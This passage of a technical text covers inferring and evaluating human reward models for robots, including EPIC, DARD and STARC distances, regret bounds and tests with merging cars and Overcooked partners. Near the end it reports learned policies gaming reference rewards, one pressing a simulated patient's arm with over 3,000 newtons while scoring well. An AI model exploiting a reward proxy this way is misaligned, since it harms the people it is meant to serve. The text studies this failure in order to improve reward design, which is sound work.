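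The last row is much worse because the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a driver in a tight spot can only brake hard or swerve onto the hard shoulder, and she brakes. The robot's list of her options is braking hard, easing off and changing lanes. Hard braking is the most unpleasant option on that list, so the robot infers that she enjoys it. If the list had also included the swerve, the robot would have inferred that she avoided something worse.

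The average regret of 2.059 comes from only 24 runs, and one run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it. The median regret was zero in every row. Wrong lists therefore usually made no difference to the robot's plan but occasionally led to very high regret.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards long lists of options, which make the worst case less likely. But extra copies of one option distort the Boltzmann model's probabilities, as in the experiment by Bobu and colleagues on near-identical routes. A designer should therefore add options that differ, such as using the hard shoulder, rather than more ways of braking.

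### People who teach and people who just act

People may behave differently if they know that a robot is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If both the grass and the pavement are allowed, someone going about her business uses whichever she likes, but someone who wants to teach the robot walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching will therefore take a person on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden, which is a mistake if she was just walking home.

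If the designer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet, she should assume that people simply act. Milli and Dragan prove this for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff:

- A teacher does at least as well as an ordinary person with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, because teaching means adapting to that robot.
- An ordinary person does at least as well with that robot as with one that expects teaching, because the first robot responds in the best way to ordinary behaviour.

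It follows that mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person is never worse than mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher. In theory, a teacher does best with a robot that expects teaching.

Data from 60 people did not support this last prediction. Ho and colleagues (2016) had paid participants two cents a point to cross a grid with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In half of the conditions, they asked participants only to score well. In the other half, they told participants that a learner would see their route and earn them a bonus. Milli and Dragan used these routes to infer which colours were dangerous. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did slightly better, though the difference was not significant.

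One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the model assumes. The ordinary model was a better fit for 30% of these people. But when the researchers simulated this mixture, the robot that expected teaching still identified the right colours 90% of the time and did better than the robot that did not expect it. Real teachers must therefore also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

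The teaching model was the better predictor of what these teachers did, but it led to worse inference. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example, which works equally well with drivers. Three observations come from hurried drivers and six from patient ones:

| | Closes the gap | Holds speed | Makes room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried drivers, observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient drivers, observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
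| Both models, for hurried drivers | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, for patient drivers | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, for patient drivers | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. But if the robot initially assumes both types are equally common, a driver who holds speed is equally likely to be of either type under model 1. Under model 2, such a driver is twice as likely to be patient as to be the other type, which happens to be the true proportion. The probability of identifying all nine drivers correctly is 4/27 with model 2 and 1/8 with model 1.

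In this example, model 2 does better because its error cancels another one, the robot's belief that the types are equally common. If the robot knew that two thirds of the drivers were patient, model 1 would do better. Even without that coincidence, a robot can infer people's rewards well from a model that is badly wrong about how often they hold speed, as long as the model is wrong by the same factor for every type. This is because inference uses only the ratio between an action's probabilities under different rewards.

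### Checks for the designer

The designer can test how much the inferred reward depends on her assumptions by refitting it with discount factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, with a shorter planning horizon and with a longer list of options. She should then compare the plans the car chooses, since very different weights may lead to the same merge. If the plan changes, she knows which assumption to investigate. Even if it doesn't, the models may still share a flaw, such as a missing feature.

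She can also shift each weight away from its best value and see how much worse the model fits held-out data. If doubling the weight on being boxed in hardly changes the fit, the recordings don't determine that weight, and she needs recordings of different situations rather than more of the same.

She can test her method more directly on simulated drivers. She would give them known rewards and plausible biases, generate as many recordings as she has of real drivers, and check whether the method recovers the rewards. This tests the method only against the biases she includes. Hong and Bhatia, and Chan and colleagues, worked this way in their simulations, but she will learn more from using her own scenes and features than from their grids.

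An evaluator can find some problems by asking recorded drivers which options they noticed and whether they were trying to show the car something. Freedman and colleagues advise having the robot fall back on a safe default whenever a person does something the model treats as impossible, because the model's list of that person's options is then certainly wrong.

If the robot is to serve people, she should also test it on volunteers whose reward she has set. Paying them by points, as in the experiment with the coloured tiles, lets her compare the inferred reward with the true one. For the merging car, she can focus on testing predictions instead.

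## Comparing a learned reward with the true reward

Even if the designer could look up a driver's true reward, she would still need a way to measure how far her learned reward is from it. Simply subtracting one from the other gives misleading answers.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

Take the previous section's driver again, who can go straight home in one step or take a side road in two, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose that under his true reward, the side road is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 and going straight home is worth 5, so he takes the side road. Compare three learned rewards:

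| | Straight home | Side road, first step | Side road, second step | Side road in total | Better route | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5.6 | Side road | 0 |
| Rescaled | 50 | 20 | 40 | 56 | Side road | 60.4 |
| Shaped | 5 | 11 | −6 | 5.6 | Side road | 13.5 |
| Slightly wrong | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.6 | Straight home | 1 |

The last column gives the square root of the summed squared differences. The only reward that leads to the wrong route is the closest to the true reward by this measure.

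The rescaled reward multiplies every number by ten, which changes no decision. The shaped reward uses potential shaping, which assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here the side road has a potential of 10 and the other two states have 0. The driver gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 when he enters the side road. He loses 10 when he leaves it a step later, which is discounted to 9. Along any route, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, which is the same for every route that starts there.

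The reward in the previous section, which gave 90 for entering a side road and −99 for leaving it, was an ordinary reward shaped with a potential of 100. It misled the robot because the shaping terms cancel only at the driver's discount factor, and the robot used a slightly different one.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding anything other than potential shaping can change the best policy in some environment.

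A learned reward can easily differ from the true reward by a shaping term. In the Boltzmann model, shaping with a potential Φ lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action probabilities stay the same and no amount of recorded behaviour can reveal the shaping.

### What a trained policy can hide

Researchers usually compare a learned reward with the true one indirectly, by training a policy on the learned reward and scoring it with the true one. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward can fail this test because the training algorithm did not optimise it well, and a bad reward can pass because its faults don't matter in the test environment. For example, if a driver prefers the motorway to the main road and the main road to a farm track, a robot that has the last two the wrong way round will still take the motorway, but it will take the farm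 track when the motorway is closed.

Gleave and colleagues saw a related failure in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning methods train a reward and a policy together. The two policies trained this way scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). But new policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

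### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which needs no trained policy. It first converts each reward R into a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of that reward:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average. A high potential at s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels this effect. The term with s′ cancels the effect of the potential at s′, the state the move leads to, and the last term removes constant shifts.

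In the example with three states, there are nine possible pairs of a current and a next state. Suppose the true reward is zero for the six pairs not in the table, and that all states are equally likely. The canonical values are then:

| | Straight home | Side road, first step | Side road, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.57 | −0.23 | 1.57 |
| Shaped | 1.57 | −0.23 | 1.57 |
| Slightly wrong | 2.00 | −0.80 | 1.67 |

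The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two sets of canonical values and convert it into the Pearson distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so the rescaled reward has a distance of 0 from the true one. The slightly wrong reward has a distance of 0.05.

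The designer also has to choose a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition (a state, an action and the next state) counts in the correlation. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that broadly covers all plausible transitions.

### The regret bound

The distance limits how much reward is lost by following the policy π_B, which is best for the learned reward R_B, instead of π_A, which is best for the true reward R_A:

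loss under R_A ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound applies even in environments where nobody has tested the reward, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there.

However, the bound is very loose. If γ = 0.99, K = 10 and every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is 16,000 times the distance, so it gives no information unless the distance is below 0.0125.

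The bound also concerns loss to the person whose reward is being learned. This is the right measure for a robot that serves that person, but not for the merging car. If a driver only slightly prefers not to yield, a learned reward that reverses this preference causes him almost no loss, but a car that relies on it and merges could still cause a collision.

### How well EPIC predicted performance

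In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues trained four reward-learning methods on synthetic data generated from the true reward. They computed each distance with transitions from random actions, from an expert and from a mixture of both. They then trained policies on the learned rewards, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
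|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance from the true reward also scored well in both mazes. But none of the four distances is between 0.10 and 0.40, so the experiment doesn't show how large a distance a designer can tolerate. The scores are also noisy. With the wall moved, the reward learned from preferences produced a better policy than the true reward did.

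The researchers designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The expert almost never goes there, so the distance on expert data is almost zero, yet a policy trained on Mirage fails completely. Only the mixture reveals the problem. A designer who had only recordings of good driving, which are like the expert data, would miss it.

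EPIC also did well on hand-written rewards. In a simpler task, where an agent moves along a line, it gave equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001, while two alternative measures gave them distances of 0.58 and 0.56. In a small grid world, EPIC gave a distance of 0.27 between two rewards that have the same best policy on dry ground but different best policies if the agent can slip off a cliff.

### Impossible moves and DARD

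EPIC's canonical form averages over all pairs of states, even when no move from one to the other is possible. Suppose the roads in the example are one-way, and a learned reward matches the true one on all three possible moves but gives 20 for going from the side road back to the start. No driver can make that move, yet the EPIC distance is 0.95, close to the maximum.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately include such impossible moves in the comparison because they may become possible elsewhere. If the road became two-way, a robot with this reward would shuttle back and forth. But the value a learned reward assigns to a move that never occurs in the data is mostly accidental. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

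Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the moves:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Only the last term can still contain impossible moves, and those moves are usually close to possible ones. On the one-way roads, DARD never uses the reward of 20, so the distance is 0.

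Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. These are the results with transitions from random actions:

| Task | Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to reward labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
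| Reacher | Fitted to reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rated both rewards about as badly as unrelated ones, although the policies trained on them did well. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but its values, 0.050 and 0.064, were close even though one policy scored more than twice as much as the other.

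DARD assumes that the environment will respond in the same way after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves have nearly equal rewards, as in robots that act in very short time steps. For a car in traffic, the model of the environment has to include how other drivers react, so an error in that human model can distort the distance the designer uses to judge a reward.

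### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) that take three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Remove potential shaping, along with any differences that average out over an action's possible outcomes. An example is the pair of rewards for stepping right on the slippery grid, which both averaged 1.
2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
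3. **Measure.** Compute an ordinary distance between the two results.

One way to carry out the first step is to choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and compute

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the total reward that π can expect from state s, and S′ is the state that results from the action. This measures how much better or worse an action is than what π does on average.

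If π chooses between the two routes at random, the true reward gives the side road 0.3 and straight home −0.3. The slightly wrong reward gives them −0.2 and 0.2. After normalising, the two rewards are exact opposites, so the STARC distance between them is at its maximum. EPIC gave the same pair a distance of 0.05.

### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC and STARC give different results because they treat the size of a loss differently. The driver loses 0.6 by taking the wrong route, which is small compared with rewards of 4 or 5. But his best and worst options also differ by only 0.6, so he loses everything that depended on the choice. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with the difference between the best and worst options, and they build this comparison into two definitions. In these definitions, J₁(π) is the total reward of policy π under the true reward R₁, R₂ is the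 learned reward, and d is the distance between R₁ and R₂.

A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all pairs of rewards, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

A small distance then guarantees that following the learned reward can lose only a small share of what is at stake.

A distance is complete if, roughly, the inequality also holds in reverse. For some constant L, there are always two policies that R₂ ranks wrongly, or as equal, and whose difference under R₁ is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d. A large distance then means that a large relative loss is possible.

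Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, and the two routes show why. If the first step of the side road is worth 1.4 + ε under the true reward and 1.4 − ε under the learned one, the whole side road is worth 5 + ε under the true reward and 5 − ε under the learned one. The robot therefore goes straight home and loses ε, the entire difference in true reward between the two routes. As ε shrinks, the EPIC distance approaches zero but the relative loss stays at 100%, so no constant U can work. The earlier regret bound still holds because it uses the overall size of the reward, which hardly changes.

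EPIC is not complete either, since it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. DARD can fail in the same way, and Skalse and colleagues note that nobody has shown whether it limits regret. All STARC distances are sound and complete, and any two distances with both properties differ by at most constant factors.

One good reason to prefer the relative measure is that the size of a reward depends partly on shaping. Giving the starting point a potential of 5 lowers the reward for both routes by 5 without changing any choice. But the relative measure leaves out how much the person cares about the choice, so a robot that gets a trivial choice wrong can have the maximum STARC distance. The designer therefore also needs to know how much the choice matters to the person.

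Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the most similar STARC distance. Changing how STARC measures size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873.

Estimates in larger environments were much less reliable. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. A random reward scored 1.38 and the negative of the true reward scored 1.71, so the estimates ranked the rewards in the right order, but a designer could not have used them to confirm that a reward was correct.

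### Recent use and criticism

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that EPIC and DARD need far more transitions than designers usually have. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In a simulation with eight states, shaping should not have changed the canonical value of one move. It made no difference when all transitions were available, but with 77% missing, the value had a standard deviation of 7.4. They propose a distance that relies more on the transitions in the sample. They also object that STARC needs value functions, which can take about as much computation as the policy training these distances were meant to avoid.

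Some researchers now use EPIC in training as well as evaluation. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise its EPIC distance.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. Language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them after seeing the resulting policies. The best rewards were much closer to the benchmark's own reward than random ones were. On one set of tasks, their EPIC distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the best rewards, distance had almost no correlation with score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on the other.

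This doesn't contradict the PointMaze results, where the good and bad rewards were far apart. When all the candidates are fairly close to the reference, other properties may matter more, such as how easy a reward is to learn from. The researchers also sampled transitions only from competent policies, the kind of data that failed to expose Mirage.

The same study casts doubt on the reference rewards themselves. In two tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well on scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A learned reward with zero distance from such a reference reward would have the same faults.

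### Without the true reward

All these distances compare a learned reward with the true reward, which no designer has for a real person. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for data sets that contain true rewards, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

The designer can still use these distances in the trials with simulated drivers described in the previous section, where she knows the rewards. If she computes the distance as she adds recordings, she can see how much data her method needs. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues found that the distance and the policy's regret followed each other closely throughout training.

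She can also measure the distance between candidate rewards without knowing the true reward. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two candidates are 0.5 apart, at least one of them must be 0.25 or more from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a reward is more likely to be correct if several methods produce similar rewards, but methods that share a flaw can also agree on the wrong one.

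Distances between learned rewards can also help to group people. Nyanhongo and colleagues tried to identify which agent had produced a behaviour by finding the known agent with the most similar rewards. Their distance was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests, but the gains were often small. With one learning method on a grid, it identified the correct agent 86.2% of the time, compared with 84.9% for EPIC and 82.3% without removing shaping.

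### Bounding the loss over many possible rewards

The designer can check how badly a policy would do under all the rewards that are plausible given the recordings, rather than relying on one learned reward. Brown and Niekum (2017) do this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They draw many rewards from the posterior, the probability distribution over rewards given the recordings. For each reward, they calculate how much worse the robot's policy is than the best policy for that reward. They then take a high percentile of these losses.

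With 1,000 sampled rewards, the 950th loss in ascending order estimates the level that 95% of plausible losses stay below. Using the 961st loss instead would give 95% confidence of not underestimating this level. This calculation treats the samples as independent, but each sample from the sampling algorithm resembles the one before it, so the margin above the 950th loss should be wider.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, and that the person follows the Boltzmann model with a β that the designer chooses. It also requires either a simulator or a model of how the environment responds.

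In 200 random grid worlds, the upper bound on the loss averaged 0.94 after one demonstration. The bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials across different numbers of demonstrations. An older bound, which ignores how likely each reward is, was 143 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies after one demonstration of safe driving:

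| Policy | Collisions | New bound | Bound from feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-count bound compares only how often each feature occurs in the demonstration and under the policy. It rated the policy that tries to hit cars as safer than the one that never hits any, because the safe policy used the lanes differently from the demonstrator.

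The new bound can fail if the designer trusts the person too much by setting β too high. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time, values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but with β = 50 the bound was often lower than the true loss. The bound can also fail if every candidate reward lacks a feature that the driver cares about.

Later work uses the bound to decide what data to collect. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the robot asks for the information that should lower the bound most. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

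### A driving test for the robot's values

A person who can't write down her reward can often say which of two outcomes she prefers. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) use such answers in *Value Alignment Verification* to build a "driver's test", a short set of questions that checks whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's.

Suppose a car's owner cares only about time and hard braking. She would accept one hard brake to save ten seconds but not to save four, so she considers a hard brake as bad as losing somewhere between four and ten seconds. The test checks whether the car's reward leads to the same two choices. If the reward treats a hard brake as being as bad as losing two seconds, it fails, because the car would brake hard to save four. If the reward sets the figure at nine seconds and her true figure is five, it passes. But the car would then not brake hard to save seven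 seconds, when she would want it to, and she would be worse off by the equivalent of two seconds. Testing more time savings between four and ten seconds would reduce the possible error.

With more features, each question rules out part of the space of possible weights. Brown and colleagues prove that such a test can verify exact agreement if the robot always chooses the best action for its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. In one small grid world, two questions were enough. A test that only checks what the robot would do in certain states can't verify exact agreement, because a robot that rates several actions equally may pick the right one by chance.

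Researchers collected preferences from a simulated person in a driving simulator and turned them into tests. The best tests classified every reward correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy fell to 72%.

The designer could give such a test to the merging car before selling it, with questions based on the owner's answers. She can't question the driver approaching in the left lane, but she could ask volunteers in a simulator to choose between pairs of merges from his position. Their answers would show whether her learned reward ranks the merges the same way they do. However, people may choose differently when they have only a second or two to react to a car.

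## Testing a human model on people who respond to the robot

The designer has to let her car act among drivers to learn how they react to it. In an interactive test, the robot acts on its model's predictions, and people or simulated people respond. Such a test can reveal errors that recordings can't, but it has difficulties. The model has to predict responses to actions that nobody has seen a robot take, and people change as they get used to the robot. Their answers to questions are imperfect evidence of what they want. The worst failures are also rare, and they are too dangerous to stage.

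### Watching a merge and making one

A planner needs to know, as *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) puts it, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Recordings show what B did when somebody chose to take action X. This can differ from what B would do if the robot took that action, because people choose suitable moments to act.

Suppose 100 drivers approach the merging point one after another. Seventy are patient and always yield, and thirty are in a hurry and yield half the time. People who want to merge can often tell the two groups apart because patient drivers ease off early, so they merge in front of all 70 patient drivers but only 10 of the hurried ones.

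| | Drivers | Recorded merges | Yielded in the recordings | Would yield if a car always merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Hurried | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 75 (94%) | 85 (85%) |

A model fitted to the recorded merges predicts that drivers yield 94% of the time. With the earlier payoffs of +10 and −100, merging seems worth +3.1 on average. But if the car merges in front of everyone, only 85% yield, and the car loses an average of 6.5 per merge. More recordings of the same kind would only make the designer more confident in the wrong number. In the notation of causal inference, she has estimated P(yield | merge) but needs P(yield | do(merge)), where "do" means that the car merges regardless of what the driver is like.

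In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue for predictions of the second kind to avoid overconfidence. The overconfidence gets worse if the model receives the car's whole future path as an input. People usually complete a merge only if the other driver makes room, so in nearly every completed merge in the recordings, the other driver yielded. A model trained on such paths will predict yielding for any path that ends in the left lane. If the car will follow its path whatever the other driver does, that driver's response at each moment can depend only on what the car has done so far.

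The designer could give the model the cue that human drivers use, such as easing off early, so that it predicts correctly for each type of driver. But some cues, like a nod or a glance in the mirror, rarely appear in traffic data. Another approach is to assume what causes a driver's behavior to change. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what a driver would do if the robot car were absent and attributes any difference to the robot car. The paper calls this a useful approximation but notes that a real driver may be braking because of someone three cars ahead.

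A randomised test needs no such assumption. In a driving simulator, the designer can choose at random whether the car merges or waits. Patient drivers are then equally common in both groups, apart from chance differences, and the share of drivers who yield when the car merges estimates the number she needs. Randomising also produces cut-in merges, which were missing from the training data in Swamy and colleagues' experiment.

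### People get used to the robot

Suppose the designer's car brakes whenever a driver refuses to make room. Drivers who meet it often will learn that they can refuse without consequence. If 85% yielded in the first month, perhaps only 60% will yield a year later. A car that pushes in might have the opposite effect. In both cases, the driver's behaviour H depends on the robot's past actions, so a model that was accurate in the test can become inaccurate because the robot used it. Similarly, a factory worker who has come to trust a robot arm may reach into its path earlier than she did on her first day.

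In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from 36 people who had played a cooking game with AI partners, eight rounds in a row with each. Several participants thought that one partner, MEP, had improved over the rounds, and several others thought it had got worse, although its network stayed the same throughout. Some of these participants had probably changed their own play and attributed the difference to MEP.

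The same researchers also tested a sudden change of behaviour by swapping one simulated partner for another mid-session. One partner was rewarded for moving about, another was rewarded for standing still, and a third was penalised for picking up plates. Their AI partner, CooT, chooses its actions based on the last five games, and it needed one to six games to do as well with the new partner as it would have done without the switch. Switching between fixed programs doesn't reproduce how people usually change, which is more gradual and partly in response to the robot.

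Short studies miss most of the ways people adapt to a robot. *TRAFA* (2026) predicts where a user is about to place a part in an assembly task, so that it can give feedback before a mistake. The researchers tested it on 20 people and acknowledge that the short sessions limit what they can conclude about learning or changes in behaviour with repeated use. A user who relies on the warnings may stop checking her own work, and the model's data on how she places parts would then be out of date.

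### What people say they want

If the robot is meant to serve someone, the designer can ask that person how well it did. The answer is useful, but the designer still has to infer the person's reward from it, as with any other behaviour. A passenger may say she wants the car to be more assertive and then grip her seat when it is. She may also be polite to the researcher, or remember only the last merge.

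The cooking study shows that ratings and results can diverge. One AI partner earned 51.0 points per game with people, who rated its collaboration 2.0, while another earned only 40.5 but was rated 2.7. Half of the participants named CooT as their best partner, yet 13 of the 36 comments on it were negative. MEP received 11 negative comments, and only eight participants named it as best. Each measure is informative, but none of them is the participants' true reward.

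The score in the game isn't the human players' true reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An AI partner that ignored this kept adding onions to the tomatoes, and the pair produced worthless soup. An evaluator who counted points would blame the player's odd strategy or the partner's poor one, depending on what she assumed the player wanted.

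One remedy is to give answers an error rate, as the Boltzmann model does for actions. Suppose the designer is initially undecided about whether a passenger prefers fast merges, and such answers are right 80% of the time. One answer in favour then makes the preference 80% likely, and a second, independent answer would raise this to 94%. But if the passenger misunderstood the question, she will probably misunderstand it again, so repeating it adds almost nothing. Her choice between two cars for her next trip would be better evidence than asking again, because it has different sources of error.

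### Failures too rare to observe

The designer can't ask volunteers to refuse to brake on a real motorway. She could wait for drivers to refuse on their own, but she would need a very large number of uneventful merges to show that a failure is rare.

If each merge fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n merges is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate she can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

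(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3.0, or

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 merges without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 merges without a failure, or 1,000 hours at one merge every two minutes. If one merge fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

The rule also requires independent trials. Suppose 40 volunteers each face 750 merges, for 30,000 in total, and one driver in 50 in the general population reacts dangerously every time. There is a 45% chance that none of the volunteers is such a driver. In that case every merge could go well even though the true failure rate is 2%, which is 200 times the limit the designer thought she had shown. A test with 40 volunteers can only show that fewer than about 7% of drivers react this way.

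If a designer changes the human model or the planner, earlier test merges with real drivers are only partial evidence that the car is safe, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. Partly for this reason, designers run most of their trials on simulated people.

### Simulated stand-ins in a shared kitchen

A simulated stand-in is a program that takes a person's place in training or testing. It can run through 30,000 merges overnight without anyone getting tired or hurt. The designer needs to know whether a robot that does well with stand-ins will also do well with people.

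Much of the evidence comes from Overcooked, the cooking game that Wang and colleagues used. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 shared points. They can't walk through each other, so a cook who mispredicts the other gets stuck in a corridor. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced the game as a research test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), with five kitchen layouts and recordings of human players. They found that AI partners trained only with copies of themselves cooperated poorly with people.

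Such a partner can become very specialised. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained partners this way in a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone. A partner scored 200 with a copy of itself but only 10 with a partner trained by the same method from a different random starting point. The robot's human model was in effect a copy of the robot, and testing against that model gave the highest score of any method in that kitchen.

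Researchers therefore use stand-ins based on people. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the moves in recordings of human players. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, list the data behind theirs, which came from the 2019 recordings:

| Kitchen | Trials for the training stand-in | Trials for the test stand-in |
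|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 14 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | 13 | 5 |
| Cramped Room | 14 | 5 |
| Forced Coordination | 9 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues use separate human stand-ins for training and testing the robot, which is good practice. But it means that the stand-in used for testing is a small network trained to imitate three to five games. The network also has no memory, so over a trial of about 1,200 time steps it can't learn the robot's habits or lose patience with it, as a person might.

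### Where the winner stayed the same

The newer studies compare ways of training a robot partner. These methods differ mainly in the simulated partners the robot practises with, so to that extent the studies also compare human models.

Zhang and colleagues trained their AI partners with a varied group of partners in many randomly generated kitchens, which did not include the five standard ones. In the standard kitchens, their method beat every rival when paired with the stand-ins. It also came first with 73 people, each of whom played in one of two kitchens. Kang and colleagues made simulated partners avoid certain situations so that they would find different ways of working. Their method came first in all five kitchens, both with stand-ins and with 40 people.

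Kang and colleagues took good precautions. Each participant played 35 one-minute games, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method controlled their partner. The researchers balanced the order across participants.

In both papers, the method that won with the stand-in also won with people. This supports using stand-ins, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the winner was the new method the researchers were proposing. Researchers can check a new method against a stand-in many times while developing it, and a method that then fails with people may never be published. A designer with six candidate models and no favourite also needs the rest of the ranking to hold with people.

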